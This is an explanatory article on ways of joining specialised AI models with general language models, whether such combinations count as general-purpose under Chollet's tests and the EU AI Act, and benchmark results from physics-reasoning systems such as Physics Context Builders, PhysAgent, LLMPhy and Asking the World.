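# Combining specialised AI models into one system, and whether the result is a generalist

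## Ways of combining specialised models, and what would make the result a generalist

Developers train or tune a specialised AI model for a single kind of input or task, such as transcribing speech, forecasting the weather, playing chess or predicting how objects move. They often join such models to one another, or to a general model such as a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and can respond to questions on almost any subject. The two main questions are whether the combined system is general-purpose and whether its mistakes stay inside the specialised part that made them, where engineers could find and fix them.

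A small example helps to distinguish the parts. A robot in front of a tower of toy blocks has to predict whether the tower will fall and decide what to do about it.

The first half is physics. A stack of blocks stands only if, at every level, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the block that carries it. Suppose three equal blocks are each 10 centimetres wide, and each sits 4 centimetres further right than the one below. The top block balances on the middle one because its centre is 4 centimetres from the middle block's centre, and the edge is at 5. The middle block alone would balance on the bottom one for the same reason. But the two upper blocks together have their centre of mass 6 centimetres to the right of the bottom block's centre, past its edge, so the tower falls. A physics engine, a program that computes motion from equations, will predict this correctly every time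 if it has the right positions and weights.

The physics engine can't help with the second half, deciding what to do. There may be a glass of water to the right of the tower, or a child may have asked everyone to leave the tower alone. Whether to take the top block off, move the glass or ask somebody depends on goals and on ordinary facts about households, which a language model has picked up from text and a physics engine lacks. So the two could share the work. The physics module takes the camera picture and outputs a sentence, "the upper two blocks will tip to the right", and the language model combines that sentence with the person's request and picks an action. The sentence is the interface, meaning whatever one module passes to the next. The interface could also be a list of objects with coordinates, or a vector, which is a row of numbers that the networks can use but a human reader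 can't interpret.

### How developers join the parts

The simplest arrangement is a *pipeline*, in which modules run in a fixed order and each uses the output of the one before. For example, a vision network turns a picture into a list of blocks, a physics engine predicts how those blocks will move, a language model uses the prediction to choose an action, and a controller moves the robot arm. If the vision network misplaces a block by two centimetres, the physics engine will make its prediction for the wrong arrangement of blocks, even if its calculations are correct.

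In a *tool call*, the language model controls when the physics engine runs. It receives the request, writes an input for the engine, runs it and works from the result. It can also run the engine again with a changed input, for example to find out what happens if the top block comes off first. Most requests need no physics, and for those the model doesn't run the engine. This introduces a new kind of error, because the model may guess an answer that it should have used the engine to calculate.

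A *router* picks one model or method for each request. "Will it fall?" goes to the physics module and "write a story about the tower" goes to the language model. In this simple form, a router can't handle the robot's question, which needs both. *Toward modular models*, an article from Microsoft Research, describes a family of methods called MoErging, in which separate contributors train expert models and a developer fits the routing afterwards. The survey behind that article compares 29 such methods and sorts most of them by how they produce the routing. Some train a classifier on the experts' data, some compare the request with a numerical summary of each expert's training set, some set up the router without explicitly training it, and some learn the routing for one target task. The choice determines how much of the contributors' data the router's developer needs to see.

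In an *ensemble*, several models answer the same question, and a vote, an average or a judge decides the final answer. For example, five physics predictors could each forecast the tower's fall. Combining their forecasts may make the result more reliable, provided the five do not make the same mistakes, but it does not help with the problem of the glass of water.

*Model merging* combines the weights of separate networks into a single network. Weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what a network has learned. If two networks have the same layout, a developer can combine their weights number by number, most simply by averaging them. The merged network has no interface between the original models, and no part of it can be identified as, for example, the physics module.

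A *mixture of experts* is a single network, rather than a router with separate specialist models behind it. Its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a learned gate uses a few of them for each token, the word-sized piece of text that a language model processes at a time. The gate and experts normally train together, so an expert may not specialise in anything a person would call a subject. MoErging instead adds the routing after the experts have finished training.

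Finally, developers can build a *network of agents*. Each agent is a model, usually a full language model, that has its own role and can send messages. One agent might watch the tower, another might plan, and another might look for faults in the plan, and developers don't need to fix the order of these steps in advance. Microsoft Research counts such systems as a kind of routing too, in which the experts are whole language models and the system can choose between them again at every step.

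Products mix all of these methods. Tracing mistakes depends mostly on whether the parts stay separate after they are combined. Microsoft Research hopes developers could identify a bad expert, such as one that learned from biased or copyrighted data, and remove or retrain it alone. That is plausible for a pipeline, a tool call or a router. It is much less plausible for merged weights, because the developer can redo the merge without the bad model but cannot find that model's share in the merged network. In its article, Microsoft Research presents the benefits as possibilities that need substantial further research, and describes methods for coordinating experts as largely unexplored.

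### Three tests of a generalist

Whether any of these arrangements amounts to a generalist depends on the test, and there are at least three in circulation.

The breadth test counts how many different kinds of task a system does competently. The idea behind it is old: the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pictured the mind as a wide collection of special-purpose programs, and in 1968 he defined AI by the tasks that machines perform (Chollet, 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence*). This is the easy test for anyone who combines specialists. A router over a chess program, a weather model and a speech transcriber covers three kinds of task, and each model for a new kind of task adds another.

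The joint-task test is harder. A joint task, such as the robot's question about the tower, needs the abilities of two or more parts at once, so no part can do it alone. The test matters most to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of a human being, to come out of cooperation between specialists, an idea known as the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. A network that can do only what its members could do one at a time is still just a collection of specialists.

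The nearest thing to a formal version comes from research on language. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) says, roughly, that a model generalises compositionally if success on its training stories brings success on every other story that can be formed from the same words and grammatical rules. Duneau tested quantum-circuit models and ordinary neural networks on very short stories in which people move between places and pick things up. The two designs scored within 5% of each other on two of the tests, but at least 10% apart on systematicity, which researchers usually understand as the handling of new combinations of familiar parts. These tests combined words within one model, which differs from joining a physics engine to a language model, so for combined systems the result is only a warning that similar scores on other tests do not guarantee similar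 skill at recombining parts.

To pass the new-task test, a system must be competent at a task that neither its parts nor the way they are joined was designed or trained for. John McCarthy, another pioneer, wanted machines that could do tasks they had never seen. The test's best-known advocate today is François Chollet, who published his 2019 paper while at Google.

### Why a large collection of skills can fail

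Chollet argues that chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person but no evidence of it in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability that would also have served for many other things. A machine may lack that ability, because a developer can supply the skill by other means.

Chollet describes two ways a developer can make a system skilled at a task without making it generalise better. The developer can write the knowledge in by hand, or provide so much training data that hardly any situation is new. He shows how simple the second can be with a lookup table that matches each new input to the nearest stored one and returns the stored action. Given unlimited data, the table can "solve" any video game, but it generalises only to inputs close to the stored ones, and more data doesn't change that. His real-life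 example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, non-champion players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

The paper defines the distinction formally. A *task* generates situations and scores the responses to them. An *intelligent system* faces the task and produces a *skill program*, which responds to the situations. During training, the system produces a program, the program responds to a situation, and the system revises itself using the feedback. During evaluation, the program responds to new situations. Intelligence is how efficiently the system produces skill over a given scope of tasks, relative to the knowledge it started with, the experience it received, and how much the new situations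 differ from the old ones.

In these terms, a finished specialist is a skill program, which Chollet describes as a frozen version of a system's abilities at one task. A router over three hundred finished specialists switches between three hundred frozen programs. The training runs and the engineers who chose the tasks had already turned experience into skill. If the builders add a module every time the system fails at something, its list of skills grows without limit, but the system still has no ability to acquire a skill itself. Chollet explicitly allows that a system with little or no power to generalise can show high skill "at any number of tasks".

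Adding more test tasks does not reveal the problem either if the developers know the tasks in advance. Chollet criticises multi-task language benchmarks such as GLUE and SuperGLUE for this reason, because their tasks are public and developers can prepare for them. He proposes using tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. If the tasks are new only to the system, the test may measure how well its developers anticipated them.

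None of this shows that a combination of specialists must fail. If the blocks contained magnets, a tower that ought to fall could stand. A person who saw this once or twice would adjust, but a pipeline with a fixed engine for ordinary blocks would keep predicting a collapse until an engineer changed it. A language model that can write a new simulation with a magnetic force might correct the prediction without the engineer. The combined system would then contain a component that produces skill programs, and its claim to generality would rest mainly on that component and hardly at all on the number of modules around it.

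The best reply to Chollet is that users and regulators encounter a system's breadth. Someone who gives a system two hundred kinds of task and gets competent work on each has no reason to care how efficiently it acquired the skills. Chollet concedes much of this. He writes that performance on a task is a perfectly appropriate measure if handling the task as specified is all that anyone wants, and he does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the one true one. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, argues that definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems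 trivially pass, while Chollet's, which is built around one class of abstract puzzle, risks being so tight that the benchmark measures only aptitude for those puzzles.

The reply holds as long as the two hundred tasks stay as they were when the developers tested them. The tasks of self-driving cars and household robots, which are Chollet's own examples, do not stay the same, so counting such a system's skills predicts little about how it will handle a situation its developers did not plan for.

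### The legal test in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main regulation on artificial intelligence, defines general-purpose models and systems separately, but both by breadth. Under Article 3(63), as the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives it, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. Under Article 3(66), a general-purpose AI system is "based on a general-purpose AI model" and can serve a variety of purposes. Neither definition mentions joint tasks or new ones. The Act's 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

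How wide is a wide range? The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give up on listing tasks and use a stand-in. The indicative criterion is that training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary sums that a computer performs) and that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Language earns its place because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. For many language models there is a simple estimate of the compute:

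C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in training. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which makes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the line. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, and at 1.3 × 10^23 it is over.

The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality. A model above the compute threshold is not general-purpose if it does only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below the threshold can still be general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise describes the threshold as "not an absolute rule". In one worked example, a model of weather patterns or physical systems trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose, because it generates neither language nor pictures and does only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission therefore counts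 a physics module as a specialist, however much compute was used to train it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A hand-written router could combine a chess program, a speech transcriber, a weather model and hundreds of other narrow models into one broad system. On the wording of Article 3(66), this would not be a general-purpose AI system, because it is not based on a general-purpose model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 100*, the Act's explanatory note, supports this reading. It counts a system as general-purpose when a general-purpose model forms part of it and, "due to this integration", the system can serve a variety of purposes. The Act has no category for systems whose generality comes from combining narrow models.

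This is an interpretation of the text, not a ruling, and it has weak points. Article 3 defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". A merged network is a single network, so it could qualify under Article 3(63) if it is broad enough itself, whatever models it was made from. It is much less clear whether a router and three hundred separate networks could count as one model. The origin of the specialists also matters. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's life, so a specialist that a company has tuned from its own language model may still legally be the general model. The gap in Article 3(66) would then cover only systems whose parts were narrow from the start.

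Broad systems with no general-purpose model may be rare among those that attract attention. The European Commission says on its AI Act help pages that an AI agent will "typically" contain at least one such model, but adds that it is difficult to be more precise because the Act does not define agents. A broad system without one would still be an "AI system" under Article 3(1) and subject to the rules for AI systems. The block-stacking robot does contain a language model, but if it can only stack blocks, it does not serve a variety of purposes and is not a general-purpose system either.

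How models are combined also affects how training compute is counted for the largest ones. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If a developer made the model by merging weights, the Commission wants the compute behind those weights to count towards that total. This rule does not apply to a router in front of separate networks, because it merges no weights.

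### Why testing the parts does not test the whole

Whichever test of generality one prefers, somebody has to run it on the assembled system, and it is tempting to test the modules one by one instead. Take a pipeline of five stages, each of which is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and no stage corrects another's, the whole is right with probability

0.98^5 ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. A failure rate of one in fifty for each stage has become almost one in ten for the system. With twenty stages the figure is about 67%.

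The estimate depends less on the assumption of independence than one might expect. The pipeline would be right 98% of the time if all five stages failed on exactly the same inputs, and 90% of the time if their failures never coincided. So long as each stage keeps its 98% and any single failure spoils the result, the pipeline's accuracy lies between those two figures, and corrections by later stages can only raise it. The 98% is more doubtful, because engineers measured it on inputs they had prepared for the purpose, while inside the pipeline a stage works on the previous stage's output.

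When one module's output feeds another, the system can fail even though each module works as designed, because the two may use the same term differently. Suppose a physics module outputs "stable" for any tower that will stand if nobody touches it, but the planning model that receives this output uses "stable" to mean that the robot's arm may brush past the tower. Both pass their own tests, yet the robot knocks the tower over, and an engineer who checks each module separately will find no fault in either.

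Mismatches of this kind occur between pairs of modules, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of modules. A system of n modules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten modules and 190 for twenty. A strict pipeline of ten modules has only nine handovers, and one purpose of a well-defined interface is to prevent modules from interacting in other ways. In a network of ten agents where any agent can message any other, all 45 pairs could have mismatches. Testing every pair would still miss a fault that needs three modules to appear. In the tower of blocks, for example, the top block is safe on the middle one and the middle one is safe on the bottom one, but the three together fall over.

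## A small physics-describing model that feeds a general model

A physics module can pass its findings to a language model as ordinary sentences. In *Synthetic Vision* (2024), Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues combined a small vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, with a much larger general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The small model writes a description of the objects in a picture or video. The large model receives that description as extra input and answers the question. The team calls the small models Physics Context Builders, and presented a later version of the paper at a computer-vision conference as *Physics Context Builders* (2025).

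This design avoids retraining the large model, which is expensive at GPT-4o's size and which the model's owner may not allow. Instead, anyone can train a small open model and paste its output into the large model's input. The main general models in the experiments, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but they are still useful for seeing how such a combination behaves.

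### How the module learns to describe a scene

The training data comes from a simulator. Because the simulator records the position of every object, a program can write a correct description of each simulated picture without human labelling. The team then trained PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion weights, to produce those descriptions from the pictures alone.

They did not retrain all 3 billion weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

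W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million numbers, while B and A together hold 64,000 at the team's chosen rank of 16. Across all of PaliGemma, training changed 1.24% of the parameters. A module for stacked objects and another for moving ones can therefore share the same base model and differ only in their LoRA weights.

For a stack, the description lists the parts from bottom to top and says how far each sits from a reference point. An invented example:

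> Parts from bottom to top: red cube, green cube, blue cube. Offsets: (0.00, 0.00), (0.04, 0.00), (0.08, 0.00).

The description does not say whether the tower will stand, because Balazadeh and colleagues left that out of the training texts. If the cubes weigh the same and are 0.10 wide, this is the three-block tower described earlier, which falls. To work that out, the general model, GPT-4o, has to do the centre-of-mass calculation or use a rougher substitute. It also has to get the widths from the picture, because the text doesn't give them. The "physics" module is therefore closer to a measuring instrument, and the general model does much of the physics.

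For videos the team tried two formats. One is a narration of the collisions in order. For a short invented scene it might run:

> There are two collisions. Before the first, the red metal sphere rolls in, while the green rubber cube and the yellow rubber cylinder stand still. The sphere hits the cube. The cube then slides into the cylinder.

The other format is a structured record of each video frame, in which tags mark the objects, their positions and their speeds. Without the tags, part of the record for the same scene might be:

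> Frame 2. Sphere, red, metal: location (0.2, 0.5), velocity 0.1. Cube, green, rubber: location (0.5, 0.5), velocity 0. Cylinder, yellow, rubber: location (0.8, 0.5), velocity 0. Past collisions: none.

The structured format did worse than the narration on counterfactual questions, even though it includes the objects' positions and the narration doesn't. One such question is whether the sphere would have hit the cylinder if the cube had been absent. A reader can't tell from the narration. The structured record shows all three objects on one line, so a careful reader can work out that the sphere would probably have reached the cylinder unless friction stopped it.

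### The two benchmarks

Falling Tower, the team's own benchmark, contains nearly 4,900 simulated pictures of stacked objects and about 73,000 questions. Some questions test only whether a model sees the scene correctly, such as how many objects there are or which one is above the purple cube. Others ask whether the tower, or one object in it, will stay in place. The team also 3D-printed a set of objects, stacked them and took 20 photographs, with five questions on each, to test whether training in simulation carries over to real pictures.

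*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other benchmark, a set of 20,000 five-second computer-generated videos in which cubes, spheres and cylinders slide on a flat surface and collide. Its descriptive questions ask about what is visible, such as an object's colour. Explanatory questions ask what caused an event, predictive questions ask what will happen after the video ends, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if, say, one object had not been there.

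All but the descriptive questions are multiple choice, and more than one option can be right. The strict score counts a question as correct only if the model judges every option correctly. A model that judges 90% of options correctly, with independent errors, would get about 66% (0.9^4) of four-option questions right. Yi and colleagues designed the benchmark to separate seeing from causal reasoning, and it did so in their own tests. The baseline that did best on descriptive questions answered 86.4% of them correctly but only 25.1% of the counterfactual ones.

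### What the descriptions added

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Balazadeh and colleagues measured. The CLEVRER rows use the strict score and the narrated descriptions. The last column shows results for PaliGemma tuned to answer the questions directly, without a general model.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with module | Small model tuned to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower stand? (simulated) | 59.6 | 85.1 | 87.6 |
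| Will the tower stand? (photographs) | 55.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| CLEVRER, descriptive | 62.7 | 75.6 | 92.9 |
| CLEVRER, explanatory | 30.7 | 41.6 | 94.7 |
| CLEVRER, counterfactual | 18.7 | 28.2 | 68.4 |

The descriptions improved GPT-4o's answers on simulated towers more than the scores alone suggest. Two versions of PaliGemma without the team's training both scored exactly 39.1% on this question, which suggests that they gave the same answer every time. If so, always giving the opposite answer would have scored about 61%, slightly more than GPT-4o did on its own. With the descriptions, GPT-4o was right about 85% of the towers, so it was clearly using the offsets.

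GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, rose from 53.1% to 84.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 60.5% to 84.9%. The three general models ended within half a point of one another, which suggests that the module, not the general model, limited performance in simulation.

The gains on CLEVRER were smaller. With narrated descriptions, the three general models improved by 10.9 to 19.9 points on explanatory questions but by only 1.7 to 9.5 points on counterfactual ones. With the structured format, the counterfactual gains shrank to between 0.5 and 3.5 points. The only score to fall was the share of explanatory options that GPT-4o judged correctly, which dropped from 65.5% to 61.1%. The share of explanatory questions it got entirely right still rose by 4.2 points, so its mistakes must have become concentrated in fewer questions.

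Balazadeh and colleagues write on their conference poster that turning images directly into text "loses subtle cues", and they blame this for the weak results on counterfactual and predictive questions. The contrast between the benchmarks fits that explanation, because a short list of offsets captures nearly everything that decides a tower's outcome, while a collision's outcome depends on directions, speeds and timing that the narration mostly leaves out. The module also receives only eight frames from each five-second video, about one every 0.6 seconds, so a brief contact can fall between frames and be missing from the text.

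But the structured record contains positions and speeds, and it helped less than the narration, so missing information can't fully explain the result. The small model may have written wrong numbers, or GPT-4o may have struggled to use long lists of correct ones. The team tried narration because language models learn mostly from text written by people. An engineer could separate these causes by giving GPT-4o the simulator's perfect records in place of the small model's output. If the score jumped, the small model would be at fault. Otherwise, the problem would be how GPT-4o reads the records.

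### Twenty photographs

The results on real pictures are much less certain because the test used only 20 photographs. GPT-4o's rise from 55% to 70% on tower stability amounts to three more correct answers, and the 95% confidence interval around 70% runs from roughly 48% to 85%. Always answering "stable" would have scored 65%, since 13 of the 20 towers were stable.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the module. Its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 73.7% on whether a single object would stay put, and from 60.0% to 57.9% on whole towers. The lower figures match 14 and 11 correct answers out of 19, so one photograph seems to have been left out of the count. Differences of one or two answers are too small to show alone that the module harms Gemini.

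On the single-object question, though, the models that scored lowest on the photographs without help improved with it, while the strongest got worse. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rose from 60.0% and 52.6% to 75.0% and 70.0%. InternVL 3.0, an open VLM with 8 billion weights, fell from 84.2% to 76.5%, much as Gemini did. With help, all four models, including Gemini, scored between 70% and 77%. The general models may have relied on the module's description even where their own reading of the picture was better. With so few photographs this is only a guess, but it is a risk in any system where a general model treats a specialist's report as fact.

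When both used the module, GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o almost exactly on simulated towers. On the photographs, it scored 40% to GPT-4o's 70%, getting six more towers wrong. A bad description can't easily explain this difference, because both models used the same module. The difference probably arose in how each general model handled the description, and the tests in simulation gave no sign of it.

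A text interface makes such faults easier to investigate than a vector of numbers does. An engineer can check the offsets in the description against the photograph, and if they are right, the mistake happened in the general model. But this helps locate an error only after someone has noticed that the final answer was wrong.

### The same small model as a specialist

In the last column of the table, PaliGemma answers the questions by itself. On simulated towers it beat GPT-4o with the module by only 2.5 points. On CLEVRER it scored 94.7% against 41.6% on explanatory questions and 68.4% against 28.2% on counterfactual ones. Networks that other researchers designed specifically for CLEVRER scored even higher. One of them, CRCG, reached 99.8% and 78.3%.

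The text interface probably explains part of the gap. The specialist goes straight from the video frames to an answer, so it can use details that no description would mention. But the two versions of PaliGemma also had very different training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the interface. The specialist trained for about 37 hours on about 150,000 CLEVRER questions, generated from the same templates as the test questions. The describing module trained for about 2.3 hours on writing descriptions, and the team gave GPT-4o no practice on CLEVRER questions.

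The team's other experiments show how much the practice mattered. A version of the specialist scored 15.3% on counterfactual questions after one pass through the training questions and 41.0% after three. Those versions answered each multiple-choice question in one go. When the team split every question into yes-or-no questions, one for each option, the three-pass score rose to 68.4%, and the explanatory score rose from 69.0% to 94.7%. The general models also got the split questions, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But a specialist's score can move by more than 25 points with no change in the physical information it receives.

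The specialist is therefore much stronger at its own task, while the combined system is broader. GPT-4o with the module can still write a letter or translate a contract, because nobody changed its weights, whereas PaliGemma after its training on CLEVRER questions is a tool for answering questions about colliding shapes. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn in *PhysMind* that a VLM trained for physics can lose some of its general abilities. But the combined system's breadth comes from GPT-4o, and the module adds only better answers in one small area.

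The combination does somewhat better on joint tasks. Predicting whether a simulated tower will stand is a modest example, since the module supplies measurements that GPT-4o couldn't reliably make, and GPT-4o judges stability, which the module's descriptions leave out. The case for the combination is much weaker on new tasks. A module trained on rigid blocks can't describe a bag of rice or a puddle, so engineers have to build another simulator and train another module. Chollet would not count this kind of growth as generality, because the engineers do the learning.

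General models have also improved without modules. *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 alone scored 77.2% on explanatory questions and 51.3% on counterfactual questions in a subset of CLEVRER. These scores are well above GPT-4o's with the module in 2024.

### Choosing between two modules

Balazadeh and colleagues used a triage agent to choose between modules. This agent is a general model that receives the question and a picture and sends them to either the stacked-objects module or the moving-objects module. GPT-4o chose the correct module for 87.7% of the tower questions and 94.7% of the collision questions. GPT-4o-mini did better, with 97.0% and 98.7%.

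GPT-4o's errors were mostly failures to choose. It made no selection in up to 12.3% of cases, which is exactly the share of tower questions it got wrong. These errors are fairly harmless, because the system can ask again or answer without a module. A confident wrong choice is worse, because it gives the general model a description from a module that never learned about such scenes. The test was easy, since there were only two modules to choose from and a stack of blocks looks nothing like a table of sliding shapes. We can infer little from it about choosing among fifty modules with overlapping subjects, or about routers that learn their choices from data.

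A falling tower that knocks a ball across a table would need both modules, but the triage agent picks only one. The team lists chaining or combining modules as future work. Other limits matter just as much for building a general physics system this way. The benchmarks cover only rigid bodies, with no liquids, cloth or bending materials. Training depends on a simulator that can label everything, so ordinary internet video is hard to use. The modules describe what is in the frames but do not predict what comes next, so the team did not test them on CLEVRER's predictive questions.

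### Off-the-shelf vision models instead of a trained describer

In *PhysBench*, Chow, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a general model's grasp of physics without training a module of their own. They began by studying where models go wrong. On their benchmark of 10,002 questions about objects, scenes and motion, GPT-4o scored 49.5% and people scored 95.9%. Experts who examined a sample of GPT-4o's mistakes attributed 37% to misperception and 34% to missing knowledge.

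The team's system, PhysAgent, addresses both. It adds three existing vision models: Depth Anything estimates distances, SAM outlines objects, and GroundingDINO finds objects from a written name. It also stores written physical rules, such as how a shadow moves when the light does. GPT-4o uses these as aids and still receives the picture itself. Chow and colleagues report that this improved GPT-4o's performance by 18.4%.

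Two of their comparisons are relevant to the text interface. Asking GPT-4o to reason purely in language gave what they call catastrophic results. They also tried ContPhy, an earlier system that passes visual information through its own detection network and fixed logical templates instead of letting GPT-4o look directly. It did worse than plain GPT-4o on three of the four kinds of task, and the team suggest lost information as one cause, along with templates too rigid for varied questions. This is a reason to give the general model a specialist's report as well as the picture, not instead of it.

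Chow and colleagues also tested their system on five tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as choosing where to grip an object. On average, the arm succeeded 52% of the time with GPT-4o alone, 66% with PhysAgent's help and 76% when the team tuned the general model itself on physics questions. Here too, training a model directly on the subject helped more than pairing it with specialist models, at least where the developer had access to the model's weights.

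## A general model that builds and runs physics simulations

A general model that receives only a description of a scene has to work out the physics itself, and GPT-4o did this badly once objects collided. Developers can instead let the model run a physics engine as a tool.

Mind's Eye (Liu and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. *LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2024) explains that the language model in Mind's Eye runs an experiment in a physics engine and uses the outcome to answer a question. The process doesn't loop, so the model can't replace a poor simulation with a better one.

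LLMPhy, built at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories, adds a feedback loop between the language model and the physics engine. The language model writes a short program that sets, for example, the sliding friction of a bottle to 0.4. The engine runs the program, and the system measures how far the simulated objects stray from the recorded ones. The language model then receives this error along with its earlier programs and writes a revised program, for up to 30 rounds. Because the variables have ordinary names, the model can use what it has learned from text, such as that a glass that slid in the video instead of toppling probably has less friction than the last program specified. A similar loop works out which object stands where by comparing a rendered picture with the real one.

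Cherian and colleagues tested LLMPhy on 100 simulated problems in which a pusher hits a tray of bottles and glasses and the system has to predict which ones stay upright. GPT-4o scored 32.1% when it answered straight from the pictures, six human volunteers scored 54.2%, and the best version of LLMPhy scored 66.3%. The team credits part of this result to the language model's knowledge of physics, because CMA-ES, a standard numerical search, scored 59.7%. But the best version of LLMPhy also used a newer model, GPT-4.1, to read the pictures. When both methods used GPT-4o for that step, LLMPhy scored 62.0% and CMA-ES 59.7%, with overlapping margins of error. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a fitted simulation, whichever method does the fitting.

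### One billiards question from video to answer

Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University built Asking the World, a system in which a numerical search fits the simulation's numerical values and a general model makes the other decisions. The model is Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which the team did not train for this purpose. One example pairs a video of a billiards table with the question of what would happen if the brown ball were not there.

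Gemini-3-Flash first watches the video, reads the questions and lists the relevant objects. It passes a short description of each object to SAM 3, a vision model that outlines objects and follows them from frame to frame. In this example, one outline is missing at first, and Gemini-3-Flash gets the error corrected. Other specialised models then add the third dimension. Depth Anything 3 estimates distances and the camera's position, Track4World follows points through space, and SAM 3D Objects builds a solid shape from a single frame. Together, the models record each ball's position at each moment.

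Gemini-3-Flash also has to choose how to represent each object physically. The team's simulator, PolyWorld Engine, offers rigid bodies, soft bodies, cloth, ropes and fluids. Billiard balls are rigid, so the unknown numbers describe how they move and bounce. A soft body would also need a stiffness value. The model can revise its choice later. In another of the team's examples, it starts with a rigid body, detects that the object in the video deforms, and switches to a soft body.

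The next step is to find the numbers that make the simulated balls move like the filmed ones. The system uses the cross-entropy method, which tries a batch of random guesses, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch near them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ball starts at 1 metre per second and stops after 2 metres, and that only its rolling resistance c is unknown. If we round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, a ball with starting speed v rolls a distance of

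d = v² / (20 × c)

The search starts from a guess of 0.05 with a spread of 0.02 and draws six candidates:

| Candidate c | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated distance (m) | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Error (m) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.29 |

The two best candidates are 0.02 and 0.03, with a mean of 0.025 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.005. The method blends these with the old values. If the old values count for one fifth, then

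new guess = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.030

new spread = 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.008

The next batch therefore falls closer to the right answer. If its two best candidates are 0.022 and 0.026, the guess moves to 0.0252, close to the true value of 0.025. In the real system, each candidate is a set of numbers, and for rigid objects the error includes differences in position and rotation along the entire track. The spread of candidates can't fall below a set minimum, so the search keeps exploring. The search also fits a short stretch of video first and then longer ones, so that later collisions can refine the numbers.

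When the match is good enough, Gemini-3-Flash locks the simulated world against further changes. To answer the question, it makes a copy, removes the brown ball from the starting state, and runs the copy with the fitted numbers. It then gets a list of collisions from the engine and uses it to answer. Other questions about the same video can use the same world.

The list of collisions is a deliberate choice of interface. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) argues that language models struggle with raw simulation output, which gives every object's state at every time step, and do better with named events such as "ball rolls over obstacle". In the Physics Context Builders experiments, narrated collisions also helped more than tables of positions and speeds.

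### How much the simulation adds

Zeng and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on 100 scenes from CLEVRER, the benchmark of colliding shapes, and 100 from ContPhy. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2024) designed ContPhy to cover materials that CLEVRER leaves out. (Chow and colleagues used the same name for a question-answering system.) ContPhy's simulated videos show liquids of different densities running past sticks into containers, cloths dragged over hidden objects, weights hanging from ropes and pulleys, and soft balls that bounce, dent and fall into pits. Some of its questions are predictive or counterfactual. Others are about physical properties, such as which liquid is denser, or are goal-driven, about what change would bring about a given result.

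The table gives the percentage of questions that each version answered correctly. All four use Gemini-3-Flash.

| What the general model has | CLEVRER | ContPhy |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.4 | 47.1 |
| Video, outlines, tracks and shapes | 42.1 | 51.4 |
| The same, plus one simulation | 75.4 | 59.1 |
| The same, plus revision and further experiments | 82.3 | 68.0 |

On CLEVRER, the version with accurate tracks but no simulation answered only 9.7% of the counterfactual questions correctly, about the same as random guessing. With one simulation, it answered 70.8%. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in PhysMind, a predecessor that the same group published a month earlier. When the general model could see the recovered tracks but not rerun the scene, its counterfactual accuracy fell from 71.9% to 16.2%, while its accuracy on predictive questions hardly changed. A prediction often just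 continues motion that is visible in the video, but a counterfactual can depend on a collision that never happened, so the video doesn't show its outcome.

On ContPhy, one simulation added 7.7 points, compared with 33.3 on CLEVRER, and revision added another 8.9. A likely reason is that the material of a metal cube is obvious, whereas a first attempt at simulating a cloth or a liquid is more likely to use the wrong representation or numbers. The samples are small, though, and the gain from revision amounts to 29 questions out of 325.

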